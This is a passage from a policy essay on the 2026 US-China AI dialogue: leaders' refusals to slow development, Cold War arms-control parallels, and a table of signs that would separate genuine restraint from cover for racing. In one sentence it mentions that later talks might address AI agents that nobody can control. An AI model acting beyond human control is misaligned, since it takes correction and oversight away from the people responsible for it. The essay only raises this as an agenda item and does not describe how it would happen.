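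Trump rejected the idea the next day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces" and said the United States was ahead of China and should stay there because "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September, days after agreeing to the dialogue with China, he said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, according to Mint's *Trump’s AI game plan*.

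He repeated the refusal in Shenzhen in November, but reports of his words differ. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while VOA quotes the phrase as "globalist regulation". VOA's wording might leave room for a deal between the two countries, whereas Business Standard's would rule out strict rules of any kind.

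Beijing also rebuffed the call, though it didn't say outright that China would refuse to slow down. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The next day he called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control and said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). The state-run Global Times was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China, according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

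This is some evidence against Dodge and Hochberg. If China wanted a slowdown so it could catch up, it might have welcomed a call for one from a leading American company. But the call came with chip restrictions that would keep China behind, so Beijing may have been rejecting those terms rather than the idea of slowing down.

The timing of the September announcement could suggest that the dialogue is a cover for racing. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming summit. Less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, Trump and Xi announced a dialogue and an incident channel, but no slowdown. However, they had already agreed in May to restart talks, so the essay can't be the reason for them. Trump also openly rejected a slowdown and didn't offer the dialogue as a substitute, so he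 had less need of a cover. The dialogue would look more like one if an accident later made his position unpopular and he pointed to the dialogue in response.

The first-step thesis has its own problem, which is time. The superpowers took 11 years to get from the first test ban to a limit on underground tests, and another 14 to jointly test a way of verifying it. If Amodei is even roughly right about the next year, small AI deals could lead to limits much faster than that, and the limits could still come too late. By November he was concentrating on domestic law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described what Anthropic had already done voluntarily to follow them.

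### Signs to watch for

The dialogue is too new to judge by its results, but the Cold War cases suggest what to look for.

| What to watch | Favours the first-step thesis | Favours the cover thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Later rounds of talks | They move from warnings to red lines and ways to test for them | They repeat general statements |
| Methods of checking | Engineers from both countries try out a measuring tool together | Ministers keep meeting, but nobody works on tools |
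| Arguments at home | Officials cite the talks when they propose stricter rules | Officials cite the talks when they reject stricter rules |
| Winning over sceptics | Leaders defend the deal as it stands | Leaders promise more money for military AI in return for support |
| Behaviour of companies | Developers delay a model to meet a shared standard | Developers move risky work to where the standard doesn't apply |

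Bessent has said that future rounds of talks could cover responses to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). An agreement on such responses would be evidence that the talks are a first step towards restraint, but putting the subjects on an agenda would not.

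The last row of the table is the AI equivalent of underground nuclear testing. If both countries agreed to test every frontier model before its release, a company could still keep its strongest model unreleased and use it to design the next one. The public would see only tested models and might feel safer, while the race continued where outsiders couldn't see it. To detect this, governments would need to know what companies run inside their own data centres as well as what they sell.

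A joint trial of a measuring tool would probably be the strongest sign that a government is open to restraint. It would attract little public attention, so it would provide little cover for racing, and a government would have few reasons to spend time on it unless it thought it might one day want a limit.
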